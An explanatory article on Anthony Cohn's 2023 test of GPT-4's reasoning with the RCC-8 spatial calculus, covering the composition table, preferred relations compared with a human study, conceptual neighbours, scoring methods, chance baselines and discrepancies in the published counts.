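# Anthony Cohn's 2023 test of GPT-4's spatial reasoning with RCC-8

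## What RCC-8 is and how Cohn tested GPT-4 on it

RCC-8, the Region Connection Calculus with eight base relations, is a formal system for describing how two regions of space relate, such as whether they touch or overlap, or whether one lies inside the other. It uses no coordinates, distances or angles, which is why researchers call this kind of work qualitative spatial reasoning. David Randell, Zhan Cui and Anthony Cohn introduced the calculus in a 1992 conference paper, which won a "Test-of-time" award in 2020, according to the University of Leeds in *Qualitative Spatial Representation and Reasoning*.

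Cohn is professor of automated reasoning at Leeds and works at the Alan Turing Institute in London. In September 2023 he published a test of whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model in ChatGPT, could reason with RCC-8, the calculus he had helped to invent. Cohn (2023) explains in *An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8* that he ran the test because AI researchers usually regard spatial reasoning as a core part of common sense, and people were making strong claims about language models, some based on benchmark scores. RCC-8 is small enough to test those claims exhaustively.

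### The eight relations

An RCC-8 relation holds between two regions, x and y, and their order matters. The map of Germany has an example of each relation.

| Relation | Full name | What R(x,y) means | x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC | Disconnected | x and y share nothing, not even a boundary point | Denmark and Austria |
| EC | Externally connected | x and y touch at a boundary but share no interior | Austria and Germany |
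| PO | Partially overlapping | x and y share some interior, and neither is part of the other | The Alps and Germany |
| TPP | Tangential proper part | x is inside y and touches y's boundary | Bavaria and Germany |
| NTPP | Non-tangential proper part | x is inside y and does not touch y's boundary | Hesse and Germany |
| TPPi | Inverse of TPP | y is inside x and touches x's boundary | Germany and Bavaria |
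| NTPPi | Inverse of NTPP | y is inside x and does not touch x's boundary | Germany and Hesse |
| EQ | Equal | x and y coincide | Berlin the city and Berlin the federal state |

A region can be surrounded by another without being part of it. South Africa completely surrounds Lesotho, but the two are EC because South Africa's territory has a hole where Lesotho is.

The eight relations are jointly exhaustive, meaning that any two regions stand in at least one of them, and pairwise disjoint, meaning that no two regions stand in more than one. Exactly one relation therefore holds for any pair, so ruling out seven proves the eighth. *A Survey of Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi* (Dylla et al., 2016) uses points on a line to show what goes wrong without each property. If the base relations are ≤ and ≥, they are not disjoint, because two equal points satisfy both, and the same fact can be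 described in two ways. If the base relations are only < and >, they are not exhaustive, because equal points satisfy neither, and a standard reasoning program will report a contradiction in a consistent set of facts.

### Inverse and composition

The inverse of a relation, which some papers call the converse, describes the same two regions in the opposite order. If Bavaria is TPP to Germany, Germany is TPPi to Bavaria. DC, EC, PO and EQ are their own inverses. For example, if one region overlaps another, the second also overlaps the first.

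Composition means working out which relations are possible between regions x and z, given the relation between x and y and the relation between y and z. Often several are possible, so the answer is a set.

Some compositions leave only one possible relation. For example, TPP(x,y) and NTPP(y,z) together imply NTPP(x,z), as when a kitchen x runs along the outer wall of a house y that stands in the middle of its plot z. The kitchen is part of the house, and the house is part of the plot, so the kitchen is part of the plot. This rules out DC, EC and PO. The house doesn't touch the edge of the plot, so neither does the kitchen, which rules out TPP. The plot also contains ground outside the house, and therefore outside the kitchen, which rules out EQ, TPPi and NTPPi.

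Suppose EC(x,y) and TPPi(y,z) hold. Region x touches y from outside, and z lies inside y, touching its boundary. Since x shares no interior with y, it shares none with z, which is part of y. This rules out the six relations that require a shared interior (PO, EQ and the four part relations), leaving DC and EC. The map shows that both are possible. Let y be Germany and z Bavaria. If x is Austria, x and z touch. If x is Denmark, which borders Germany at the other end of the country, they don't. The answer is therefore {DC, EC}. If z is Hesse instead, the second relation is NTPPi and only DC is possible, because a foreign country can't touch a state that doesn't reach Germany's border.

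A person or a model can get a composition wrong by including a relation that the facts exclude or by missing one that they allow. The second mistake is easy to make when the facts exclude little. For instance, if x and z are both disconnected from y, all eight relations between x and z are possible.

A composition table lists the answers for all 64 pairs of base relations. The pairs that include EQ are trivial, because replacing a region with one that coincides with it changes nothing. Cohn left these out and used the remaining 49 (7 × 7).

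These 49 cells are not independent. The definitions of inverse and composition in the survey by Dylla and colleagues yield a rule that connects them:

inverse of (R followed by S) = (inverse of S) followed by (inverse of R)

The rule holds because both sides describe the same chain of regions. If R relates x to y and S relates y to z, then going back from z, the inverse of S relates z to y and the inverse of R relates y to x. In the second example, the rule changes "EC followed by TPPi" into "TPP followed by EC". Inversion leaves the answer {DC, EC} unchanged, so the cell for "TPP followed by EC" must also contain {DC, EC}. Cohn and Blackwell (2024) use this pair to illustrate the table's symmetry in *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* In the first example, TPP followed by NTPP gives NTPP, so NTPPi followed by TPPi must give NTPPi.

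Forty-two of the 49 cells pair off like this, into 21 pairs. The other seven are their own mirror images: DC, EC and PO each followed by itself, and each of the four part relations followed by its inverse. Under the rule, TPP and TPPi must appear together or not at all in those cells, as must NTPP and NTPPi. Someone who fills in the table by hand needs to work out only 28 cells. Someone checking a finished table can find contradictions without knowing any of the correct answers, so the rule is a useful test of whether a model's answers are consistent.

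### Conceptual neighbours

The third idea is the conceptual neighbourhood. Two relations are conceptual neighbours if one can follow the other directly when regions move or change shape continuously. Randell and Cohn introduced networks of these links in 1989 and called them "continuity networks", but Christian Freksa's 1992 term, "conceptual neighbourhood", is now the common one.

When the shadow of a small cloud drifts onto a large field, the two are first DC, then EC for an instant as their edges meet, then PO, then TPP when the whole shadow is on the field but still touches its edge, and finally NTPP. Each relation in this sequence is a neighbour of the next. DC and PO are not neighbours, because the shadow must touch the field before overlapping it. The links between neighbours run both ways, since any continuous movement can be reversed.

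EQ, the least intuitive case, has five neighbours: PO and all four part relations. Two equal regions can go straight to NTPP without passing through TPP. If one of two coinciding discs shrinks evenly towards its centre, it is clear of the other's boundary as soon as it starts to shrink, so TPP never holds. EQ's five links bring the total in the RCC-8 network to eleven.

The literature does not fully agree on which relations are linked. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) compares RCC-8 with the nine-intersection model, another formalism whose eight relations roughly correspond to those of RCC-8. The nine-intersection model measures closeness between relations differently and has no equivalent of the links from EQ to PO, NTPP and NTPPi. The training data of a language model trained on work about both formalisms would have included two slightly different networks.

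### What Cohn expected

Cohn thought GPT-4 might well do badly, because other researchers had already reported weaknesses in the reasoning of language models. But he also saw reason to expect success, because the many papers on qualitative spatial reasoning had probably gone into the training data, though OpenAI does not disclose what it used. RCC-8 is about as well covered as any spatial calculus. In January 2026, Cohn and Blackwell found 3,372 citations of the 1992 paper on Google Scholar, and another 617 of a longer account from 1997.

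Cohn doubted that this literature would help as much as its size suggests. Papers usually give the results of composition in tables, which he thought training procedures might handle poorly. The 2026 paper adds that conceptual neighbours usually appear in diagrams. The difficulty with tables is plausible because a cell reading "DC, EC" means nothing without its row and column headings, and flattening a table into a line of text may leave those headings far from the cell.

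A right answer from GPT-4 could therefore come from reasoning or from memory. To help tell them apart, Cohn repeated every experiment with disguised relation names.

### The earlier dialogues

Cohn chose GPT-4 because of a study he had done a few months earlier with José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València. In *Dialectical language model evaluation*, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo (2023) distrusted benchmark scores as evidence of common sense. Test questions leak into training data, multiple-choice questions include the answer among the options, and a good average can hide the cases where a model fails. So they held conversations instead, following up each answer with further questions to find the limits of a system's abilities.

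Some of their questions were compositions in plain English. In one, they said that x is part of y and y is part of z, and asked how x and z are related in space. In the transcripts, published as *Experimental results with GPT-3.5turbo, GPT-4 (with several interfaces) and BARD* (2023), GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT reasoned incorrectly about a tyre, a car and a garage, and concluded that x and z need not be spatially related. GPT-4 correctly answered that x is part of z.

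On more than forty scored prompts, on subjects from rotated letters to anchor chains, GPT-4 gave 30 fully correct answers and GPT-3.5 gave 19. Google's Bard also gave 30, but only 17 of its explanations were fully correct, against 22 for GPT-4 in ChatGPT and 30 for GPT-4 through OpenAI's developer interface. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo describe the scoring as their own subjective opinion, and one set of dialogues is weak evidence for ranking models. The dialogues were enough to pick a candidate for the RCC-8 test, which was meant to cover one kind of reasoning completely, as the dialogues could not.

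### How the experiments worked

In all three experiments, Cohn used ChatGPT with GPT-4, in a version labelled "May 24", and opened each conversation with a prompt that set out the task. In the runs with the standard names, he introduced the relations as part of "the well known RCC-8 qualitative spatial reasoning calculus" and stated that they were pairwise disjoint and mutually exhaustive. He then defined all eight in ordinary English. For example, TPP(x,y) "means that x is part of y and touches y's boundary", and TPPi(x,y) "is the same as TPP(y,x)". In principle, the prompt gave GPT-4 everything it needed, including the meanings of the abbreviations.

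After that, Cohn asked for one inference per prompt. In the first experiment, each inference was one cell of the composition table, and he asked GPT-4 to name every possible relation. In the second, he used the same 49 cells but asked for a single preferred relation, which he could compare with human subjects' choices. In the third, he took the relations one at a time and asked which could come immediately next under continuous change.

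Each experiment was one conversation, so by the last cell of the composition table the chat contained 48 earlier questions and GPT-4's answers to them. This may have affected its later answers, since Cohn and Hernández-Orallo had noticed that a question from late in a dialogue sometimes got a better answer when they asked it again in a new conversation. Cohn did not tell GPT-4 whether its answers were right, so it had no corrections to learn from. This had the further advantage of keeping marked answers out of the conversations, which OpenAI could use to train later models.

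He also ran each version of each experiment only once. Language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run cannot show how much of a score is luck. A gap of a few points between two runs in the 2023 study is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Cohn and Blackwell list the single runs among the study's limits, along with its use of only one model. In their own tests, they asked every question 30 times, each time in a separate conversation.

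Cohn used none of the techniques that researchers knew by 2023 for getting better answers out of a model, such as showing it worked examples first or telling it to reason step by step, because he wanted to see how the "vanilla" model would perform. He argues that special prompts or extra training may be reasonable for a specialised job, but that common sense is general, so a system that has it should not need a specially designed prompt to show it.

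The argument suits some of the questions better than others. Anyone can see that a kitchen inside a house is also inside the plot the house stands on. It is harder to list every relation that two facts leave open, for 49 pairs of facts and without a sketch. Cohn himself calls completing the table a non-trivial task even for humans, and people who attempt it naturally use pencil and paper. A low score on the whole table would therefore be poor evidence that GPT-4 lacks common sense, but a mistake on one of the easy cells would be much stronger evidence.

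## The first experiment: filling in the composition table

In the first experiment, GPT-4 had to work out the 49 cells of the composition table one at a time. The table below groups the cells by their correct answer, the set of relations possible between x and z. "TPP then EC" means TPP holds between x and y, and EC between y and z.

| Possible relations | Cells with this answer | Number of cells |
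|---|---|---|
| All eight | DC then DC; PO then PO; NTPP then NTPPi | 3 |
| DC, EC, PO, TPP, TPPi, EQ | EC then EC; TPP then TPPi | 2 |
| PO, TPP, NTPP, TPPi, NTPPi, EQ | NTPPi then NTPP | 1 |
| DC, EC, PO, TPP, NTPP | DC then EC, PO, TPP or NTPP; EC, TPP or NTPP then PO; NTPP then TPPi | 8 |
| DC, EC, PO, TPPi, NTPPi | EC, PO, TPPi or NTPPi then DC; PO then EC, TPPi or NTPPi; TPP then NTPPi | 8 |
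| PO, TPP, TPPi, EQ | TPPi then TPP | 1 |
| EC, PO, TPP, NTPP | EC then TPP | 1 |
| EC, PO, TPPi, NTPPi | TPPi then EC | 1 |
| PO, TPP, NTPP | PO then TPP or NTPP; EC or TPPi then NTPP | 4 |
| PO, TPPi, NTPPi | TPPi or NTPPi then PO; NTPPi then EC or TPP | 4 |
| DC, EC | EC then TPPi; TPP then EC | 2 |
| TPP, NTPP | TPP then TPP | 1 |
| TPPi, NTPPi | TPPi then TPPi | 1 |
| DC | DC or EC then NTPPi; DC then TPPi; TPP or NTPP then DC; NTPP then EC | 6 |
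| NTPP | TPP then NTPP; NTPP then TPP or NTPP | 3 |
| NTPPi | TPPi then NTPPi; NTPPi then TPPi or NTPPi | 3 |

Although Cohn left EQ out of the questions, it can appear in an answer. Regions x and z can be equal whenever the second relation is the inverse of the first, as in the cell for TPP followed by TPPi. Each question therefore involved eight yes-or-no judgements, one for each relation, and the 49 questions involved 392 in total.

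Cohn reports that in the run with the standard names, GPT-4 got 282 of the 392 judgements right, or 71.94%. It got 11 of the 49 cells entirely right, so the other 38 contained 110 mistakes, an average of almost three each. Sometimes GPT-4 confused a relation with its inverse.

GPT-4 never left out DC where it was possible and never included PO where it was impossible, but neither result is as impressive as it looks. DC is possible in 29 cells, and a model that always named it would never miss it, though it would wrongly include DC in the other 20. PO is impossible in 16 cells, exactly those where only one or two relations are possible. GPT-4 may have recognised that the facts in these cells allow few relations, but a model that seldom named PO would also have made few mistakes there.

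### The first answer

Cohn's first question was how x and z can be related if x is disconnected (DC) from y and y is disconnected from z. GPT-4 answered that x and z must be either DC or EC, but all eight relations are possible.

The German examples in the previous section are enough to prove this. Let y be Japan, which is disconnected from every place in that table. Then x and z can be Denmark and Austria (DC), Austria and Germany (EC), the Alps and Germany (PO), Bavaria and Germany (TPP), or any of the other four pairs.

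Two regions x and z that are both separate from y can still overlap each other, or even be the same region. GPT-4 went wrong by treating y as a necessary link, as if x and z could share space only through y. If that were true, they could at most touch each other.

In other cells, y does link x and z. If y is part of both, for example, then x and z must overlap because they share y. GPT-4 may have applied reasoning that works for those cells to one where it doesn't.

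This is one of the easy cells, where a mistake is most informative. Two towns outside Japan might be the same town, which is clear without a sketch. A long conversation can't explain the mistake either, since this was the first question and the prompt had just defined all eight relations. But Cohn asked it only once, and GPT-4 might have answered correctly on another try.

### Three ways to score a set of relations

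GPT-4's first answer was incomplete, but both relations in it were possible. The credit for such an answer depends on the scoring method, and Cohn has used three since 2023.

In EC followed by EC, x and z both touch y from outside. If y is Germany again, x and z could be Austria and Denmark, which both border Germany and are DC, or Austria and Switzerland, which are EC. The part of the Alps outside Germany also touches the German border, and it partly overlaps Austria (PO). The Austrian state of Tyrol borders Germany too and reaches the edge of Austria, so Tyrol and Austria are TPP, and the reverse is TPPi. x and z can also both be Austria (EQ).

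Only NTPP and NTPPi are impossible. If x were an NTPP of z, every point of x would lie in z's interior, including the points where x touches y. Region y would then reach into z's interior, but y and z only touch. The same argument with x and z exchanged rules out NTPPi.

The correct answer is therefore {DC, EC, PO, TPP, TPPi, EQ}. Suppose a model answers "DC, EC".

| Method | Rule | Score for "DC, EC" |
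|---|---|---|
| Per judgement | Correct yes-or-no judgements, divided by eight | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Jaccard index | Relations in both sets, divided by relations in either set | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Strict | 1 if the two sets are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Cohn's 71.94% is a score per judgement, so it includes credit for the two relations the model correctly listed and the two it correctly left out, NTPP and NTPPi. A model can therefore earn points by listing very few relations.

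Cohn and Blackwell switched to the Jaccard index for their 2024 tests. It ignores relations that are in neither the model's answer nor the correct one, so a model gets no credit for correctly leaving a relation out. Every missed relation and every wrong one lowers the score, but a nearly correct answer still scores well. If a model found five of the six relations here and added no wrong ones, it would score 5/6.

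In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell abandoned the Jaccard index as "too generous" and adopted strict scoring. They argue that a language model meant to replace symbolic reasoning should meet the same standard as existing symbolic reasoning programs. Two of these programs, GQR and SparQ, would answer every question in the benchmark correctly if someone first translated the questions into their notation.

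That is a good argument about whether to use a language model for the job. It is less persuasive if the aim is to measure a model's understanding, because strict scoring treats an answer missing one relation the same as one that is entirely wrong. Cohn's two figures for GPT-4, 282 judgements and 11 cells, are more informative together than alone.

None of the three methods takes account of the practical difference between an extra relation and a missing one. An extra relation makes an answer vaguer, but the true relation is still on the list, while a missing relation can make the answer false. Someone who relied on GPT-4's first answer would conclude that two regions can't overlap because neither touches a third, and would sometimes be wrong. A program that always answered "all eight" would never leave out the true relation, but its answers would be useless.

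### How much better than chance?

Cohn called GPT-4's score "clearly much better than chance". This is true if chance means tossing a coin for each judgement, which would score 196 out of 392 on average and rarely more than 220.

Coin-flip guessing is easy to beat, however, because the relations are not equally common in the table. Across the 49 cells, PO appears 33 times, DC 29 and EC 25. TPP, NTPP, TPPi and NTPPi appear 21 times each, and EQ 7 times. That makes 178 correct inclusions out of 392 judgements, so the right answer is no in the remaining 214. A model that named no relations would score 214/392, or 54.6%.

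The best fixed answer includes every relation that appears in more than half of the cells, which means DC, EC and PO. Its score is easy to check. For each of these three relations, count the cells that contain it, and for each of the other five, count the cells that don't:

29 + 25 + 33 + (4 × 28) + 42 = 241

Answering "DC, EC, PO" to every question would therefore score 241/392, or 61.5%. GPT-4's reported score is 41 judgements higher, or about ten percentage points.

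The other two methods rank fixed answers differently:

| Answer to every question | Correct judgements (of 392) | Mean Jaccard index | Cells wholly right (of 49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relations | 214 (54.6%) | 0 | 0 |
| All eight | 178 (45.4%) | 0.45 | 3 |
| DC, EC, PO | 241 (61.5%) | 0.36 | 0 |
| DC, EC, PO, TPP, NTPP | 227 (57.9%) | 0.45 | 8 |

These answers show how high a score can be when the answers don't depend on the questions. Only the part of GPT-4's score above that level is clear evidence that it was working out the particular case. This holds even though the comparison may seem unfair, since nobody could choose the best of these answers without already knowing the table.

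Strict scoring gives GPT-4 a larger lead over random guessing. Any non-empty set of base relations could be the answer to such a question, so Cohn and Blackwell calculate the guess rate as 1/(2ⁿ − 1), where n is the number of base relations. With eight relations, there are 255 possible sets. Someone who picked one at random for each of the 49 cells would get 0.2 cells right on average, while GPT-4 got 11.

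This baseline is low because most of the 255 sets never occur. Cohn and Blackwell point out that the relations in a cell always form a connected group in the network of conceptual neighbours. They don't use this to raise the guess rate, because they assume a language model wouldn't know it. Only 16 different sets appear in the 49 cells. Someone who knew these sets and chose among them at random would get about three cells right. Giving the same answer for every cell would get at most eight right, only three fewer than GPT-4.

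GPT-4 therefore did better than random guessing. It is less certain that it did much better than a simple rule, such as always naming the same few relations, partly because of a problem in the published figures.

### A discrepancy in the counts

The caption to Cohn's table of results gives 85 relations that GPT-4 correctly included and 49 that it missed. Together these should equal the number of relations in the correct table, since GPT-4 either found or missed each one. But 85 and 49 make 134, and the correct table contains 178. To check this, multiply the number of cells of each size by the number of relations in them:

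(3 × 8) + (3 × 6) + (16 × 5) + (3 × 4) + (8 × 3) + (4 × 2) + (12 × 1) = 178

The caption therefore leaves 44 relations unaccounted for, and at least one of its two numbers must be wrong.

If the figure of 49 missed relations is right, GPT-4 found 129 of the 178 correct relations, not 85. Cohn's total of 282 correct judgements leaves 110 mistakes, so GPT-4 must also have wrongly included 61 relations. It correctly left out the other 153 of the 214 that didn't belong. These counts are consistent with Cohn's total, so the published score of 71.94% doesn't change.

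If 85 is the correct figure instead, GPT-4 missed 93 relations (178 − 85). Adding the same 61 wrong inclusions gives 154 mistakes, and its score falls to 238/392, or 60.7%. The published total would then be too high because it left out 44 of the missed relations.

| | GPT-4, if the 85 is wrong | GPT-4, if the 49 is wrong | "DC, EC, PO" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly included | 129 | 85 | 87 |
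| Missed | 49 | 93 | 91 |
| Wrongly included | 61 | 61 | 60 |
| Correctly left out | 153 | 153 | 154 |
| Total correct | 282 (71.9%) | 238 (60.7%) | 241 (61.5%) |

The lower score would put GPT-4 slightly behind the best fixed answer, and all four of its counts would be within two of those for "DC, EC, PO". GPT-4 can't have given that answer every time, because it got 11 cells completely right and "DC, EC, PO" is never the complete answer. It would still be well ahead of coin-tossing, which would produce 238 or more correct judgements less than once in 10,000 attempts. But its score per judgement would no longer be evidence that it did better than a fixed answer, so the 11 correct cells would be the main evidence.

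GPT-4's mistakes also differ between the two readings. On the first, GPT-4 found 72% of the possible relations and named about 3.9 per question, slightly more than the correct average of 3.6. On the second, it found only 48% and named about 3.0. Since a missing relation can make an answer false, the second result is worse than the drop in the score suggests.

Cohn and Blackwell's later tests weakly support the lower score. In those tests, 28 of 33 models and model settings missed more relations in composition questions than they wrongly included, and GPT-4 would fit this pattern only if it missed 93 relations. The pattern may not hold for RCC-8 alone, because the tests cover nine calculi and most of the composition questions come from two with more than twenty base relations each, where complete answers can be very long and relations are easy to omit. Cohn put the conversations behind his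 tables online, so a recount of GPT-4's 49 answers would show which number is wrong.

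## The second and third experiments: preferred answers and continuous change

In the second experiment, Cohn asked GPT-4 about the same 49 cells but requested one relation per cell instead of a full list. Where several relations are possible, there is no single correct choice, but we can still check whether the facts allow GPT-4's choice and whether people would make the same one.

### What people choose

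The human answers come from Ragni, Tseden and Knauff's 2007 study, *Cross-Cultural Similarities in Topological Reasoning*, in which 20 students in Freiburg and 20 in Ulaanbaatar, all native speakers of German or Mongolian, worked on RCC-8 problems. The regions were coloured circles. A participant might read that the blue circle is within the green circle and the green circle overlaps the red one, then turn the page and fill in the relation between blue and red. Participants couldn't turn back or draw sketches, but they had a sheet with the wording of the eight relations.

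The study excluded EQ and the 12 cells with only one possible answer, leaving 37 problems. Depending on the problem, 30% to 87.5% of participants gave the most popular answer, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choice among eight relations. Agreement was strongest for DC followed by EC, where 35 of the 40 participants chose DC. In both countries, DC made up about 40% of all answers. Mongolian speakers chose EC more often and German speakers chose NTPPi more often, but the two groups' most popular answers were mostly the same.

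Ragni and his colleagues explain this with the theory of preferred mental models, which Knauff and two other researchers had applied to spatial reasoning in 1995. According to the theory, people imagine one arrangement that fits the facts, the one easiest to build and remember, and read the answer off it. They look for other arrangements only if the task requires it. Here people needed to give only one possible relation, so they could stop at the first arrangement. Listing every possible relation, as in Cohn's first experiment, would require them to vary the arrangement repeatedly.

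The theory could also explain why DC was popular. People have only two things to remember when the regions are separate, but three when they overlap: the part only in x, the part only in z, and the part x and z share. EQ involves only one area, but the researchers suggest that people expect things with different names to be different, so they need an extra step to imagine them as the same. EQ was the favourite in only three cells, all of which combine a part relation with its inverse.

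This explanation was partly devised after the fact. Earlier work on time intervals had produced three principles for predicting which arrangement people prefer, and only one of them carried over to RCC-8. Ragni and colleagues also write that participants preferred DC whenever it was possible, but their table shows it as the favourite, or tied for favourite, in only 19 of the 23 problems that allow it. In the other four, x and z both lie inside y, and most participants imagined them overlapping or coinciding.

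### GPT-4's choices

Cohn gave GPT-4 the same definitions as before, added that the regions were two-dimensional and in one piece, and asked for its "single most preferred relationship". For DC followed by DC, GPT-4 chose DC, as 30 of the 40 people had. It correctly explained that the two facts allow any RCC-8 relation between x and z. GPT-4 could therefore recognize the possibilities it had missed in the first experiment, when it wrongly ruled out everything except DC and EC on the same facts.

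GPT-4 sometimes justified its choice as the "cautious" or "safest" one. Nobody asked the human participants for their reasons, so a direct comparison isn't possible, but this differs from the effort-saving that the theory attributes to people. Caution is also a poor reason, because exactly one relation holds between x and z, so DC is as definite a claim as any other. For EC followed by NTPPi, GPT-4 wrote that "it's safer to assume that x and z touch at the boundary", although x and z can't touch in that cell.

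Cohn reports that GPT-4 agreed with the overall human favourite in 20 of the 49 cells, or 40.8%, and with the favourite of one language group in three more. The 49 cells include 12 that the human study left out, which have a correct answer but no human favourite. The figure of 20 is also hard to reproduce. Comparing GPT-4's printed choices with the 2007 table gives 17 matches and one tie among the 37 problems in the human study, and 8 correct answers among the other 12.

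The human table also has a misprint. Cohn and Blackwell noticed that it gives 45% for PO in the cell for NTPPi followed by TPP, although the two groups' figures, 40% and 30%, average 35%. The preferred answer there is therefore NTPPi, with 40%. GPT-4 chose neither PO nor NTPPi, so its score doesn't change. Cohn and Blackwell score later models out of 37, so the fair figure to compare with those models' scores is GPT-4's 18 of 37, counting the tie, rather than 20 of 49.

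People don't always pick the favourite answer either, so eighteen matches may not be a low score. The percentages in the 2007 table show how an average participant did on the same problems.

| | Matches with the human favourite (of 37) | Impossible relations (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Average participant | about 21 | about 4 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 4 |
| "DC" every time | 19 | 14 |

GPT-4 thus chose people's preferred answers slightly less often than a typical person did, and made about as many mistakes. The average participant chose an impossible relation in about 7% of problems in Freiburg and about 15% in Ulaanbaatar, while GPT-4 did so in 4 of 37, or 11%.

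The experiment is weak evidence that GPT-4 had human preferences. As the bottom row shows, always answering "DC" would have matched the favourite more often than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 chose DC in 15 of the 37 problems, almost exactly the human share, but often not the same ones as people. In the four problems where people preferred another relation to DC because x and z were inside the same region, GPT-4 chose DC every time. Where one region touches y and the other partly overlaps it, GPT-4 preferred EC, whereas people preferred DC. The impossible choices are more informative than the matches.

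### The impossible choices

Cohn counts seven impossible choices across the 49 cells, but his printed table appears to contain eight. His count omits EC followed by NTPP, for which GPT-4 chose EC. His totals support this, since they add up to 48 rather than 49: 20 matches with the overall favourite, 3 with one group's favourite, 18 choices that were possible but not preferred, and 7 impossible ones.

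The table below lists all eight, each with its mirror image, the cell that describes the same chain of regions from the other end.

| Cell | GPT-4's choice | Possible relations | Mirror image | GPT-4's choice there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC then NTPP | EC | PO, TPP, NTPP | NTPPi then EC | DC (impossible) |
| NTPPi then EC | DC | PO, TPPi, NTPPi | EC then NTPP | EC (impossible) |
| EC then NTPPi | EC | DC | NTPP then EC | DC |
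| NTPPi then TPP | NTPP | PO, TPPi, NTPPi | TPPi then NTPP | PO |
| TPPi then TPPi | TPP | TPPi, NTPPi | TPP then TPP | TPP |
| TPPi then NTPPi | NTPP | NTPPi | NTPP then TPP | NTPP |
| NTPPi then TPPi | NTPP | NTPPi | TPP then NTPP | NTPP |
| NTPPi then NTPPi | NTPP | NTPPi | NTPP then NTPP | NTPP |

In seven of the eight, at least one of the two given relations is TPPi or NTPPi. In the last four cells, both are, and GPT-4 named the inverse of a possible answer each time.

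TPPi followed by TPPi shows how this can happen. If x is Germany, y is Bavaria and z is a Bavarian district on the edge of the state, then Germany contains the district. The relation between x and z is TPPi if the district is Berchtesgadener Land, which borders Austria, but NTPPi if it is Aschaffenburg, on Bavaria's border with Hesse.

GPT-4 wrote that y is part of x and touches its boundary, that z is part of y and touches its boundary, and that z is therefore likely to be part of x and touch x's boundary. This describes the Berchtesgaden case correctly. But GPT-4 then gave its answer as TPP(x,z), which means that x is part of z, or in this example that Germany is part of the district. TPP(z,x), which is equivalent to TPPi(x,z), would have been correct.

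GPT-4 had the right picture but gave it the wrong label. According to Cohn, it made the same error with TPPi followed by NTPPi. He found that in the last two cells it went wrong earlier, by reading the second relation as its inverse, so the same kind of wrong answer had at least two causes.

GPT-4 also never chose TPPi or NTPPi in any of the 49 cells, although they made up about 10% of the human answers. The last four cells allow only these two relations, so it got all four wrong. GPT-4 may have avoided the two names, or it may have used TPP and NTPP whenever one region was inside another, regardless of which was larger. Its explanation for TPPi followed by TPPi fits the second possibility better.

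People also find this cell hard. Of the 40 participants, 19 chose an impossible relation for TPPi followed by TPPi, compared with 12 for TPP followed by TPP, which is the same problem with the regions in reverse order. But most of the 19 chose DC or EC, and only two chose GPT-4's answer, TPP.

The first two rows of the table involve a different mistake. Suppose y is Hesse and z is Germany. A region x that touches Hesse from outside must lie at least partly in Germany, because Hesse doesn't reach the German border. It could be Thuringia, which is NTPP to Germany, or Bavaria, which is TPP. GPT-4 answered EC, which would put x outside Germany, touching only its border. In the reverse question, NTPPi followed by EC, x is Germany and z is the neighbour of Hesse. GPT-4 again put the neighbour outside Germany, but answered DC. It explained that x and z "would not have any overlap" because y only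 touches z. But x surrounds y on all sides, so z must overlap x.

For EC followed by NTPPi, GPT-4 made both kinds of mistake. It misread NTPPi(y,z), which means that z is inside y, as meaning that y is inside z. That changed the problem into EC followed by NTPP. GPT-4 chose EC, which is impossible for that problem too, so its reasoning was faulty even apart from the misreading.

In 12 cells only one relation is possible, but GPT-4 never pointed this out. Even in the 8 where it named the right relation, it presented the answer as a preference rather than a necessary conclusion.

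### Continuous change

The third experiment had eight questions, one for each relation. Cohn asked which other relations could immediately follow it, and what movement or change of shape or size would cause the transition.

The eight questions each involve seven yes-or-no judgements, one for each other relation, for a total of 56. Each of the eleven links in the RCC-8 network counts twice, once in each direction, so the correct answer is yes for 22 of the judgements. GPT-4 got 51 of the 56 right, or 91.1%. A model that named no neighbours would get 34 right, or 60.7%.

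| Relation | Correct neighbours | GPT-4's errors |
|---|---|---|
| DC | EC | None |
| EC | DC, PO | None |
| PO | EC, TPP, TPPi, EQ | Added DC |
| TPP | PO, NTPP, EQ | None |
| NTPP | TPP, EQ | Added PO |
| TPPi | PO, NTPPi, EQ | None |
| NTPPi | TPPi, EQ | Added PO |
| EQ | PO, TPP, NTPP, TPPi, NTPPi | Missed NTPP and NTPPi |

Four of the eight answers were entirely right, a much higher share than the 11 of 49 in the composition experiment. This task involves only two regions, so there is no chain of facts to combine.

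The three wrong additions each skip a stage. In the example of the cloud's shadow and the field, EC came between DC and PO, and TPP came between PO and NTPP. TPPi comes between PO and NTPPi in the same way, with the regions swapped. The skipped stage may last only an instant, which perhaps makes it easy to miss.

In its answer about PO, GPT-4 said that the regions could reach EC if their overlap shrank to "just boundary parts". It then mistakenly added DC, for the case where they move until they no longer overlap or touch. The regions could end up in DC, but Cohn had asked for the next relation, and EC, which GPT-4 had just described, comes in between.

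The two omissions are the direct changes from EQ to NTPP and from EQ to NTPPi, which are possible, as in the earlier example of the shrinking disc. Confusion with the nine-intersection model, whose network lacks these links, probably doesn't explain the omissions. GPT-4 included a link between EQ and PO, which that network also lacks, and correctly said that NTPP and NTPPi can both change directly into EQ.

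The last point applies to all five errors. GPT-4's answers included direct changes from PO to DC and from NTPP and NTPPi to PO, but not the reverse changes. These answers contradict each other, since conceptual neighbourhood is symmetric.

However, GPT-4 did respect another symmetry. Its answers for TPP and TPPi match when the two regions are swapped, and so do its answers for NTPP and NTPPi. Its errors also come in matching pairs, except the one about PO and DC, which the swap leaves unchanged. In this experiment GPT-4 used TPPi and NTPPi freely and explained TPPi correctly in its answer about PO, so it evidently had some grasp of what the inverse relations mean. Its trouble with them in the second experiment arose when it had to keep track of three regions and state the result in a fixed order.

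### Answers and their mirror images

Comparing mirror images would have exposed many of these errors. In the second experiment, the preferred relation can differ between a cell and its mirror image, but the possible relations in one must be the reverse of those in the other. For six of the eight impossible choices, GPT-4 gave a possible answer in the mirror-image cell, and reversing that answer would have corrected the mistake. For example, it chose TPP for TPP followed by TPP, which reverses to the possible answer TPPi for TPPi followed by TPPi. The other two impossible choices are mirror images of each other, so comparing them would not have produced a right answer.

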